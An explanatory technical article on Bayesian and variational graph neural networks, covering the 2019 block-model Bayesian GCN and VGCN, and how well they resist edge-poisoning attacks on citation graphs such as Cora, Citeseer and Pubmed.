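# Bayesian and Variational Graph Neural Networks with Uncertain Graph Structure, and Their Use Against Poisoning

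## Poisoned graphs and uncertain edges

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes, such as people, proteins or documents, and edges that join some pairs of them. It computes a representation of each node by combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours. Most GNNs treat every listed edge as real, so they combine the features of two linked documents even if the link is meaningless. Bayesian and variational GNNs instead use probabilities to represent uncertainty about which edges are real or about the network's output at a given node. Early work on these methods was motivated by noisy graphs and scarce labels. But an attacker can also add false edges, so the methods are candidate defences against poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of training data.

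### Node classification and the GCN

The usual test task is node classification. Every node in one large graph has a vector of features, a few nodes have known labels, and the goal is to predict the labels of the rest. The usual benchmarks are the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation (ignoring its direction), the features record which words the paper contains, and the label is its topic. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained a network on only 20 labelled papers per class and tested it on 1,000 others, and many later studies kept this setup. The last two columns below compare that network with one that uses the same features but no edges.

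| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Share of nodes with training labels | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 5.2% | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.6% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.3% | 79.0% | 71.4% |

Papers on attacks often use slightly different graphs, such as Cora-ML (2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges) instead of Cora. They also often use only the largest connected component of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes. Many add PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes, which has no text features. Accuracy figures from the two lines of work are therefore not directly comparable.

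Kipf and Welling's network is the graph convolutional network (GCN), and with two layers it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $X$ holds the features, one row per node, and $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every joined pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node an edge to itself. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree $\tilde{d}_i$, including this extra edge, so the weight between two joined nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$.

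The network averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies by a weight matrix $W^{(0)}$, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function). It then averages over neighbours again, multiplies by $W^{(1)}$, and turns the resulting scores into class probabilities (the softmax function). Because the network averages twice, a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_{v} \ln Z_{v,c_v}$, where the sum runs over the labelled nodes and $c_v$ is the true class of node $v$. Unlabelled nodes also affect training, because averaging with $\hat{A}$ carries their features into the predictions for nearby labelled nodes.

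### What two false edges do

Averaging over neighbours works because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, so an attacker can undermine it by adding edges between classes. Suppose a paper in a citation graph has three neighbours, all of its own class, and one feature equals +1 for papers in that class and −1 for papers in the other. The plain average over the paper and its neighbours is 4/4 = 1. If an attacker adds edges to two papers of the other class, the average falls to (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, even though the paper's text and its three real citations are unchanged. With four false edges, the average would be zero and the feature would carry no information about the class.

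An attacker can exploit how the GCN's weights differ from a plain average. The weight shrinks with the degree of both nodes, so a neighbour with few edges counts for more than a well-connected one. Suppose the three real neighbours have three edges each. If each of the two intruders had one edge before the attack, the averaged feature falls from 1 to about 0.31. If each had 23 edges, it falls only to about 0.62.

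### The attacker's problem

Poisoning is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. In the formulation of Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, with $A'$ for the altered graph, the attacker solves

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X), y\big).$$

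In the inner problem, the defender trains the model as usual on the altered graph, which produces parameters $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the graph that makes this trained model err as much as possible. The set $\Phi(A)$ contains the graphs within the attacker's budget, which differ from the original in at most $\Delta$ edges. This means $\|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, since each edge fills two entries of the matrix. An exact solution is infeasible because Cora, for example, has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are roughly $10^{59}$ ways to change just ten of them, and evaluating each one properly requires retraining the model. Attackers therefore approximate, often by attacking a simpler surrogate model and relying on the damage to transfer to the real one.

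In an evasion attack, by contrast, the model has already learned from the clean graph, $\theta^*$ stays fixed, and the attacker changes only the input. This is the common setting for image classifiers. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that it is unrealistic for node classification, because the test nodes are already in the graph during training and the model is retrained when the graph changes. Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted (or local) attack tries to change the prediction for one node, such as an account in a social network, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

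Six attacks come up again and again in tests of defences:

- Random edge addition joins a target to randomly chosen nodes, usually of another class.
- DICE deletes random edges inside a class and adds random edges between classes; Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, devised it ("disconnect internally, connect externally") to help groups escape community-detection software.
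- Nettack, the targeted attack of Zügner and colleagues, repeatedly makes whichever single edge or feature change most hurts the target in a linear version of the GCN, while keeping the graph's degree distribution almost unchanged.
- Metattack, the global attack of Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, differentiates the attacker's loss through the entire training run with respect to the adjacency matrix, flips the most damaging entry, and repeats.
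- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted to graphs, relaxes each yes-or-no edge change to a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient while projecting back onto the budget, then samples actual graphs from those numbers and keeps the worst.
- The fast gradient attack (FGA) of Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, computes the gradient of the target's loss for every pair of nodes and flips the feasible pair with the largest value, one per round.

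It matters a great deal which of these a defence faces. Zügner and colleagues allowed each targeted attack as many changes as the target had neighbours, plus two. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before any attack, 61% after random edges, and 1% after Nettack. Global attacks show a similar ordering. Zügner and Günnemann measured a GCN error rate of 16.6% on the clean Cora-ML graph. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the error rose to 18.0% under DICE and 24.5% under Metattack, though their DICE had access to every true label and Metattack did not. On Citeseer, the same budget was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignored the edges.

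It is less clear why Metattack's edges are so harmful. About 80% of its changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of those joined nodes of different classes, as homophily would suggest. But DICE also joins nodes of different classes and does far less harm, so that can't be the whole explanation. Zügner and Günnemann compared the inserted edges with real ones on path length, centrality and node degree and found no clear separation, only a slight tendency for inserted edges to join distant and low-degree nodes. A defence needs something better than these simple statistics to recognise false edges.

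They also ran an experiment showing that the attack does its damage mainly through the trained weights. After changing a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, they applied weights trained on the clean graph to the poisoned one, and accuracy was still about 83%. Weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only about 50%, even when applied to the clean graph. So for a global poisoning attack, cleaning the graph at prediction time is too late, and the model has to account for uncertainty about the edges during training.

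### Priors, posteriors and the ELBO

Bayesian methods express that doubt as a probability. They start from a prior, a distribution over the unknown, and use the data to update it to a new distribution, the posterior. For an unknown $h$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives $p(h \mid D) = p(D \mid h)\,p(h)/p(D)$. Suppose 90% of the edges in a graph of papers are genuine. Two linked papers share no vocabulary, which happens for 10% of genuine edges and 80% of false ones. The posterior probability that this edge is genuine is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or about 0.53.

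For a whole graph the same calculation is out of reach. The denominator $p(D)$, known as the evidence, is a sum over every possible graph, and with 3.7 million pairs of nodes Cora has $2^{3.7\text{ million}}$ of those. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. It takes a family of simple distributions $q(h)$, for instance one that treats each edge as an independent coin flip with its own bias, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior, so the search maximises a different quantity, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

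$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid h)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h)\big) = \log p(D) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid D)\big).$$

A program can calculate or estimate everything in the first expression, which is how well the data fit under $q$ minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The second expression shows why maximising the ELBO works. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO must bring $q$ closer to the true posterior. In the one-edge example, $\log p(D)$ is $\ln 0.17$, about −1.77. Leaving $q$ at the prior value of 0.9 gives an ELBO of −2.09, and moving it to 0.53 raises the ELBO to −1.77, which matches $\log p(D)$.

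The gap closes completely only because a single Bernoulli distribution can represent the posterior exactly. With a restricted family, a substantial gap can remain, as *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) points out for Gaussian families. For graphs, the convenient restriction is to treat edges as independent, which is a poor fit for attacks because false edges that serve a single plan tend to be false together, and independent distributions can't represent that dependence.

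The network's weights are unknown too, and for these there is a cheap approximation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at every step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training this way amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout therefore leaves the random switching on at prediction time, runs the network $S$ times, and treats each run as a draw $W_s$ from an approximate posterior over weights:

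$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, W_s).$$

The average of the runs' outputs is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. The number of runs varies. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), which applies the method to a GNN for tracking particles in physics experiments, uses 100 per graph.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network can be unsure about a node for two quite different reasons. The node may be ambiguous, like a paper that belongs half to one topic and half to another. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and knowing the right weights would not remove it. Or the data may not pin down the weights, so that equally plausible versions of the network disagree. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017)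 separates the two with entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which for two classes runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even split. Writing $p_s$ for the prediction of run $s$ and $\bar{p}$ for the average over runs,

$$\underbrace{H[\bar{p}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H[p_s]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I(y; W)}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}.$$

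The first term on the right fixes the weights before measuring the entropy, so doubt about the weights can't contribute to it. The mutual information $I(y;W)$ is whatever remains, and measures how much knowing the weights would tell about the label. Here are three nodes, two classes and two runs:

| Node | Probability of class 1, run 1 | Run 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
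|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Nodes a and b have the same average prediction and the same total entropy. Both runs give ambiguous predictions for node a, whereas they give fairly confident but contradictory predictions for node b.

Node c is the troubling case for a defence. Both runs agree, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero, and it would still be zero if class 1 were wrong and every run had learned it from the same poisoned graph. Agreement among GNNs may also be weak evidence because copies trained from different random starting points, a common alternative to dropout, tend to converge to nearly the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this finding and calls it "epistemic collapse". The split between aleatoric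 and epistemic uncertainty is also open to dispute, and the ACORN study treats its own figures for both as indications only.

### Averaging over graphs, or turning neighbours down

Bahi (2026), a survey in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, lists robustness among the constraints that determine whether practitioners adopt GNNs, and covers uncertainty in a separate section with fairness and privacy. Defences that model uncertainty combine the two topics in two ways.

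One is to put a probability distribution over the graph itself. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, wrote down the prediction that follows when both the graph and the weights are unknown. In a slightly more general form, with $Y_L$ for the known labels and $E$ for whatever evidence a method uses about the edges, it is

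$$p(Z \mid Y_L, X, E) = \sum_{A} \int p(Z \mid W, A, X)\; p(W \mid Y_L, X, A)\; p(A \mid E)\; dW.$$

From right to left, the factors say how plausible each graph is, which weights training would produce on that graph, and what a network with those weights would predict. In Zhang and colleagues' version $E$ is just the observed graph; other methods bring in the features and labels too. The sum and the integral are both intractable, so in practice a program draws $M$ graphs, obtains $S$ sets of weights for each, averages the predictions within each graph, and then averages over the graphs:

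$$p(Z \mid Y_L, X, E) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(Z \mid X, A_m, W_{m,s})\right].$$

In the earlier example, suppose the method gives each of the two false edges a 30% chance of being real, independently. The sampled graphs then contain neither edge 49% of the time, one of them 42% of the time and both 9% of the time. The node's plain average is 1, 0.6 or 0.33 accordingly, and the mean over graphs is about 0.77, against 0.33 for a network that takes the edges as true. (The formula averages predictions rather than features, but the effect is of the same kind.)

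The alternative keeps the observed graph and computes an uncertainty score, usually for each node, that reduces the influence of doubtful neighbours. If the two intruders count for 0.3 of a neighbour each, the node's average is (4 − 0.6)/4.6, or about 0.74. That is nearly the same protection, with one network to train instead of one per sampled graph. However, the score only scales existing edges, so it can't add missing ones, whereas a distribution over graphs can give a high probability to an edge that the data lack, including one that an attacker removed. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because Metattack heavily favours inserting edges.

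Both calculations depend on the 30% figure. If the false edges look genuine and the method gives each a 90% chance of being real, averaging over graphs yields 0.39 and down-weighting the neighbours yields 0.38, hardly better than no defence. An attacker who knows how the method scores edges will look for such edges. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks with that knowledge, they found that many published defences had been overrated.

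## The 2019 Bayesian GCN: a community model behind the observed graph

Averaging over graphs requires several graphs, but a data set like Cora contains only one. Zhang and colleagues assume that a random process produced the observed graph. If they can estimate the process's parameters, they can use it to draw as many alternative graphs as they like.

Zhang and colleagues chose a stochastic block model, a standard tool of network analysis in which nodes belong to communities and the chance of an edge depends only on the communities at its two ends. In the basic version, each node belongs to exactly one community. *Mixed membership stochastic blockmodels* (2007) let a node belong to several communities in different proportions. For example, a paper on neural networks for genetics might cite one paper as a member of the machine learning community and another as a member of the biology community.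 Zhang and colleagues use the "assortative" variant, which builds in homophily by raising the chance of an edge between two nodes only when both are assigned to the same community for that pair.

### The probability of an edge

The model has three kinds of parameter. Each node $a$ has a membership vector $\pi_a$, whose entries $\pi_{a1}, \dots, \pi_{aK}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Each community $k$ has a strength $\beta_k$, the chance of an edge between two nodes that both act as members of $k$. A single small number $\delta$ is the chance of an edge between two nodes that act as members of different communities. The number of communities $K$ equals the number of classes.

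For every pair of nodes $a$ and $b$, the process picks a community for $a$ at random according to $\pi_a$ and one for $b$ according to $\pi_b$. If both picks are $k$, it creates an edge with probability $\beta_k$, and otherwise with probability $\delta$. The picks are independent, so both are $k$ with probability $\pi_{ak}\pi_{bk}$. Summing over the possibilities gives

$$P(\text{edge}_{ab}) = \sum_{k}\beta_k\,\pi_{ak}\pi_{bk} + \delta\Big(1-\sum_k \pi_{ak}\pi_{bk}\Big) = \delta + \sum_k(\beta_k-\delta)\,\pi_{ak}\pi_{bk}.$$

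*Node Copying* (Regol, Pal and colleagues, 2022) reports that 19.6% of the edges in Cora join papers of different classes. If the seven classes were equally large, about 523,000 same-class pairs would share some 4,365 edges, and about 3.1 million cross-class pairs would share the other 1,064. This gives rough values of 0.008 for $\beta$ and 0.0003 for $\delta$.

If two papers each belong 90% to the same community, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other six, their memberships coincide with probability 0.81, and the edge probability is 0.0003 + 0.0077 × 0.81, or about 0.0065. If the second paper belongs 90% to a different community instead, the memberships coincide with probability 0.03 and the edge probability is about 0.00054. The same-community pair is twelve times as likely to have an edge, but its chance of having one is still only about 1 in 150.

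### Finding the memberships

Given the observed graph, Bayes' rule defines a posterior over all the memberships and strengths. Zhang and colleagues use only the most probable setting, the maximum a posteriori estimate. Their experiments use flat priors on $\pi$ and $\beta$, so this is in effect the setting under which the observed graph is most likely. The textbook procedure would draw many settings from the posterior and then several graphs from each setting. They rejected this, arguing that real graphs are noisy and may fit a block model badly, so the drawn settings can vary widely and the resulting graphs can look nothing like the observed one.

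Using a point estimate removes the uncertainty about community memberships. Suppose a paper's citations fit two communities equally well. A full posterior would include settings that put the paper in either one, and the sampled graphs would differ accordingly. With a point estimate, every graph is sampled from essentially the same memberships, so if a node's membership is wrong, it is wrong in all the graphs. The graphs differ mostly because individual edges are sampled at random.

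To find the estimate, Zhang and colleagues adapt a method from *Scalable MCMC for Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels* (Li, Ahn and Welling, 2015). The memberships must stay positive and sum to 1, which ordinary gradient steps would not preserve. They therefore work with unconstrained positive numbers $\phi_{ak}$ and set $\pi_{ak} = \phi_{ak}/\sum_l \phi_{al}$, and they treat $\beta$ similarly. To avoid going through every pair of nodes at every step, they update $\beta$ using all the observed edges but only 1% of the non-edges, each weighted by 100, and update the memberships of 500 nodes at a time.

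A false edge affects this fit through the gradients. For each observed edge, the formulas of Li and colleagues compute the probability that the two nodes were acting in the same community. This probability is 99% in the same-community example above and 46% for the cross-community pair. The fit therefore treats the false edge as evidence that the two papers share a community, and the first paper's chance of acting as a member of the second paper's community rises from 1.7% to 22%. One such edge among many genuine ones will hardly move the paper's membership vector, but several edges into the same wrong community can.

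### From one graph to many

The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary GCN on the observed graph. Its class probabilities for each node become the starting value of $\pi$, and the block structure they imply gives the starting value of $\beta$.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on $\pi$ and $\beta$.
3. Draw a new graph by flipping a coin for every pair of nodes, using the edge probability above.
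4. Train a GCN with dropout on the new graph, and use the dropout to obtain several sets of weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each further graph, then average the class probabilities over all graphs and all sets of weights.

Step 1 avoids a random starting point, which Zhang and colleagues report often does not work well when there are so many values to estimate. On Cora, the memberships alone are almost 19,000 numbers. The choice of starting point also matters a lot for how to interpret the method.

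The procedure is slow. Regol and colleagues timed a single run on Cora at 512 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for their own later method of generating graphs. Fitting the block model takes a lot of computation, and step 3 flips a coin for each pair of nodes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Pubmed has about 194 million.

### Almost none of the observed edges survive

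In step 3, the observed edges influence the new graph only through $\pi$ and $\beta$, which contain information about the communities a paper belongs to but not about which papers it cites. With the rough values for Cora, a genuine edge between two same-class papers reappears in a sampled graph with probability 0.0065. About 30 of the 5,429 observed edges would appear in any given sample.

So the method removes nearly all the true edges along with the false ones, and gives each paper a handful of random neighbours instead, mostly from its own community. The stated reason for the point estimate was to keep the sampled graphs from straying too far from the observed one. It may well preserve the community structure, but the sampled graphs share hardly any individual edges with the observed graph.

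This is less destructive than it sounds, because a GCN can benefit from any neighbours of the right class. Three random papers on the same topic can smooth out the noise in a paper's word list about as well as three papers it cites. But a paper's real citations are usually closer to it than a random paper on the same broad topic, and the block model loses that finer information. It also loses the hubs. The best-connected paper in Cora has 168 neighbours, whereas the block model gives every member of a community roughly the same expected number, about four. Regol and colleagues point out that no model with independent edges can reproduce local structure of this kind.

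It also changes how one should think about the defence. The method does not single out suspicious edges and leave the sound ones in place. The protection comes from replacing the target's whole neighbourhood, and it works if the estimated membership of the target is right. The final predictions use the sampled graphs as well, so the false edges don't return at that stage. (In a later version by the same group, Pal, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Parametric Graph Learning for Bayesian Graph Neural Networks*, train on an inferred graph but predict on the observed one.)

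### Accuracy with few labels

Zhang and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary GCN that had the same layers, learning rate and dropout. They used 5, 10 or 20 training labels per class and ran each setting 50 times. They used the standard training and test nodes for every run in the fixed split, and drew new ones for each run in the random split. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Graph and split | GCN, 5 labels | Bayesian, 5 | GCN, 10 labels | Bayesian, 10 | GCN, 20 labels | Bayesian, 20 |
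|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 70.0 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Cora, fixed | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Citeseer, random | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer, fixed | 55.4 | 57.3 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| Pubmed, random | 69.7 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Pubmed, fixed | 69.7 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 76.6 |

The method helps most when labels are scarce. On Cora with random splits, the gain falls from 4.6 points at 5 labels per class to 0.4 at 20, where it is no longer statistically significant. On Citeseer it stays above 3 points throughout. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of split. With 5 labels per class on Cora, it is only 0.9 points on the fixed split.

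On Pubmed the Bayesian network is slightly ahead at 5 labels and behind at 10 and 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the block model. Pubmed has far fewer edges per same-class pair than the other graphs, and its degree distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few papers have very many edges. The density is low partly because Pubmed's 19,717 papers fall into only three classes, which makes at least 64 million same-class pairs. Even if every edge joined two papers in the same class, the average in-class density could not exceed about 0.0007, less than a tenth of Cora's. A random neighbour from such a large class gives a GCN less information than a real citation does.

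The heavy tail can't be the whole explanation, because Cora has a hub with 168 neighbours and the method works there. But later evidence supports the general diagnosis. *Bayesian Graph Convolutional Neural Networks using Node Copying* (Pal, Regol and Coates, 2019) kept the averaging over graphs but replaced the block model with another way of generating them. On Pubmed, with random splits and 20 labels per class, this version reached 77.5% accuracy, the same as the GCN. So the block model, rather than the averaging, seems to have reduced accuracy on Pubmed.

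The results of Regol and colleagues look similar on a fourth data set, a network of 18,333 co-authors in computer science. The block-model version beat the GCN by 0.3 points at 5 labels per class and by 0.6 at 10, but lost by 0.5 at 20.

### Which edges does the model find improbable?

Zhang and colleagues also examined individual edges. Of the 50 observed edges to which the fitted model gave the lowest average probability, 39 on Cora and 42 on Citeseer either joined papers of different classes or touched a paper with fewer than two edges. Of the 200 unobserved edges with the highest probability, 177 on Cora and 197 on Citeseer would have joined papers of the same class.

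The result for missing edges is well above chance, since only about one in seven random pairs on Cora would share a class. But the block model may not be the reason, because the memberships start from the output of a trained GCN that is right about 80% of the time. Pairs that the GCN confidently puts in the same class will mostly share a class, with or without a block model.

The result for observed edges is harder to interpret because it combines two conditions, crossing classes and touching a low-degree paper, and doesn't show how many of the 39 edges crossed classes. A random 50 edges from Cora would include about ten that do, plus some that touch a low-degree paper. Because the graph was clean, the cross-class edges in this check are real citations between topics, so a low probability here means that an edge is unusual, not that it is false.

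### The poisoning test

This network became a candidate defence because of a small experiment in which Zhang and colleagues attacked 40 test nodes, one at a time, on Cora and on Citeseer. For each network, they picked the 10 nodes it classified correctly with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest positive margin, and 20 random nodes that both networks classified correctly. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong.

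The number of changes was the target's degree plus two, as in the experiments with Nettack. Half of the changes removed existing neighbours and half added random neighbours with a different label. A paper with four citations therefore loses three and gains three false ones, leaving one original neighbour. Whatever the degree, the added neighbours outnumber the remaining original ones by two. Zhang and colleagues generated five attacked graphs per target and retrained on each, so this is a poisoning test.

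| Graph | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.55% | 55.50% | 0.557 | 0.152 |
| Cora | Bayesian GCN | 86.50% | 69.50% | 0.616 | 0.387 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88.5% | 43.0% | 0.448 | 0.014 |
| Citeseer | Bayesian GCN | 87.0% | 66.5% | 0.507 | 0.335 |

(The accuracy before the attack is below 100% because Zhang and colleagues chose the targets from earlier training runs and then trained again.)

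The Bayesian network lost 17 points on Cora where the GCN lost 30, and 20.5 on Citeseer where the GCN lost 45.5. The difference was even clearer in the average margin on Citeseer, which was almost zero for the GCN after the attack, while the Bayesian network kept about two thirds of its own.

The exact gaps are uncertain because forty nodes is a small sample. If the five runs on a node mostly agree, the standard error of each accuracy after the attack is 7 or 8 points, so the 14-point difference on Cora is suggestive and the 23.5-point difference on Citeseer is somewhat firmer. The target nodes were also not exactly the same for the two networks, since up to half of each list depended on that network's own margins.

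The bigger limitation is that the edge changes were random. The attacker knew the true labels but didn't try to find the most damaging edges. In tests by Zügner and colleagues, random edges did far less harm than Nettack, so resilience to random edges is only weak evidence of resilience to Nettack. In the notes to their code, Zhang, Pal and colleagues claim better resilience "to noise or adversarial attacks", but the experiment supports only the claim about noise.

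Random edges may even be unusually easy for this method to resist. The false neighbours of a Cora paper come from six wrong classes. If those classes were equally large, three random false neighbours would all belong to the same class in only 1 in 36 attacks. Usually they pull the target's membership in different directions, and no single wrong community gets a majority. An attacker who wanted to change the membership would choose all three from one class. This attack doesn't require gradients, but the experiment does not include it.

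In *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data*, Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019) compared the network of Zhang and colleagues with their own variational method, VGCN. They ran the network's released code on graphs poisoned by an attack that damages the structure in general, without targeting any classifier. The attack removed up to 2,000 edges or added up to 5,000, which roughly doubles the number of edges in Cora or Citeseer. With random splits, the network had a small advantage over VGCN when 1,000 or 2,000 edges were missing, though its results varied more than on the fixed splits. When the attack added many false edges, VGCN did better on both citation graphs.

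That is roughly what we would expect from the mechanism. A few surviving edges can be enough to place a paper in its community, and the sampled graphs then replace its lost neighbours. False edges are worse because they distort the community memberships used to generate every sampled graph.

### Is it Bayesian, or just an ensemble?

Elinas and colleagues also object to the name. They argue that the distribution over graphs depends on neither the features nor the labels, so the method is closer to an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. In their experiments they call it the "ensemble GCN".

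Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If the labels $Y_L$ and features $X$ are to count as evidence about the graph, and the features say nothing about it on their own, the posterior is

$$p(G \mid G_{\text{obs}}, X, Y_L) \;\propto\; p(Y_L \mid X, G)\; p(G \mid G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Zhang and colleagues' method keeps only the last factor. Suppose it draws two graphs, and the known labels have probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. A full Bayesian average would give the first graph four times the weight of the second. This method weights them equally because it ignores how well each graph explains the known labels.

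The objection is correct about the formula. Pal, Regol and Coates, two of whom co-wrote the 2019 paper, have since made much the same point, writing that the graph inference involves a "complete disregard" of the features and training labels. Still, "ensemble" slightly understates the method, because the distribution does depend on the observed graph, which is also data.

In practice, features and labels do shape the sampled graphs, through an initialization step that the formula leaves out. The algorithm initializes the memberships from the output of a GCN trained on every feature and every training label. It then takes a limited number of steps on an objective with many local maxima, so the final memberships probably still carry much of that information.

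But the features and labels influence the memberships only through the starting point. The quantity that the program maximises does not measure whether memberships agree with the features or labels, so further steps can erase the agreement. The extreme case is an isolated paper. The block model can use only the absence of edges, so the paper's most likely membership is whichever community would have given it the fewest edges, regardless of the words in it.

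Regol and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case, using 5 labels per class and removing every edge that touched a test node. Removing the edges reduced the advantage over the GCN from 4.6 points to 1.2 on Cora, and turned a 4.5-point advantage into a 0.7-point deficit on Citeseer. The starting point may contribute something, but most of the improvement on these two graphs seems to depend on the test nodes having edges.

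Starting the community memberships from the GCN's predictions is a concern under attack, because the GCN in step 1 trains on the poisoned graph. Regol and colleagues note that such a classifier most likely mislabels the attacked nodes, so their later defence avoids using its predicted classes. In the random-edge test, the GCN still classified 55.5% of the Cora targets correctly, so more than half of them had a reasonable starting membership. Against an attack as effective as Nettack, nearly every target would start in the wrong community, and the sampled graphs would then give it neighbours from that community.

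## VGCN: a variational posterior over every edge

Unlike the block-model network, the variational graph convolutional network (VGCN) takes into account how well each sampled graph explains the known labels. Elinas and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2020. It gives every pair of nodes its own edge probability, and training adjusts these probabilities together with the weights of a GCN so that the sampled graphs fit the known labels without straying too far from the observed graph. The model has no communities, so the sampled graphs can keep individual real citations.

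### Prior, posterior and ELBO

Write $\bar{A}$ for the observed graph, which under attack is the poisoned one. The prior treats each pair of nodes as an independent coin flip, with one bias for pairs that have an edge in $\bar{A}$ and another for pairs that don't:

$$p(A) = \prod_{i<j} \mathrm{Bern}(A_{ij} \mid \rho^{o}_{ij}), \qquad \rho^{o}_{ij} = \rho_1 \bar{A}_{ij} + \rho_0 (1 - \bar{A}_{ij}).$$

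Here $\rho_1$ is the prior probability that an observed edge belongs in the graph, and $\rho_0$ is the prior probability that an edge belongs between two nodes with no observed edge. Elinas and colleagues fix $\rho_0$ at 0.00001 and try 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 for $\rho_1$. Their copy of Cora has 5,278 edges. With $\rho_1 = 0.25$, a graph drawn from the prior contains about 1,300 of these and about 37 new ones. Even at this lowest setting, the graph contains far more of the real citations than a block-model sample, which contains about 30.

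The approximate posterior $q(A)$ has the same form, but every pair gets its own free parameter $\rho_{ij}$, which starts at the prior value. That makes about 3.7 million parameters for Cora and 5.5 million for Citeseer. With $L$ for the set of labelled nodes and $Z(A)$ for the GCN's class probabilities on graph $A$, the ELBO is

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q(A)}\Big[\sum_{v \in L} \ln Z_{v,c_v}(A)\Big] - \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\rho_{ij}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\rho^{o}_{ij})\big).$$

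The first term is the usual GCN training objective, averaged over sampled graphs. The second adds up how much the posterior differs from the prior for each pair of nodes.

VGCN learns a posterior over the graph but only a single best estimate of the GCN's weights, using the same dropout and weight penalty as an ordinary GCN. All the sampled graphs share these weights, which takes much less computation than training a new network for each graph, as the block-model method does. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects only uncertainty about edges. At prediction time, VGCN draws 16 graphs and averages the class probabilities, which was more accurate than drawing three.

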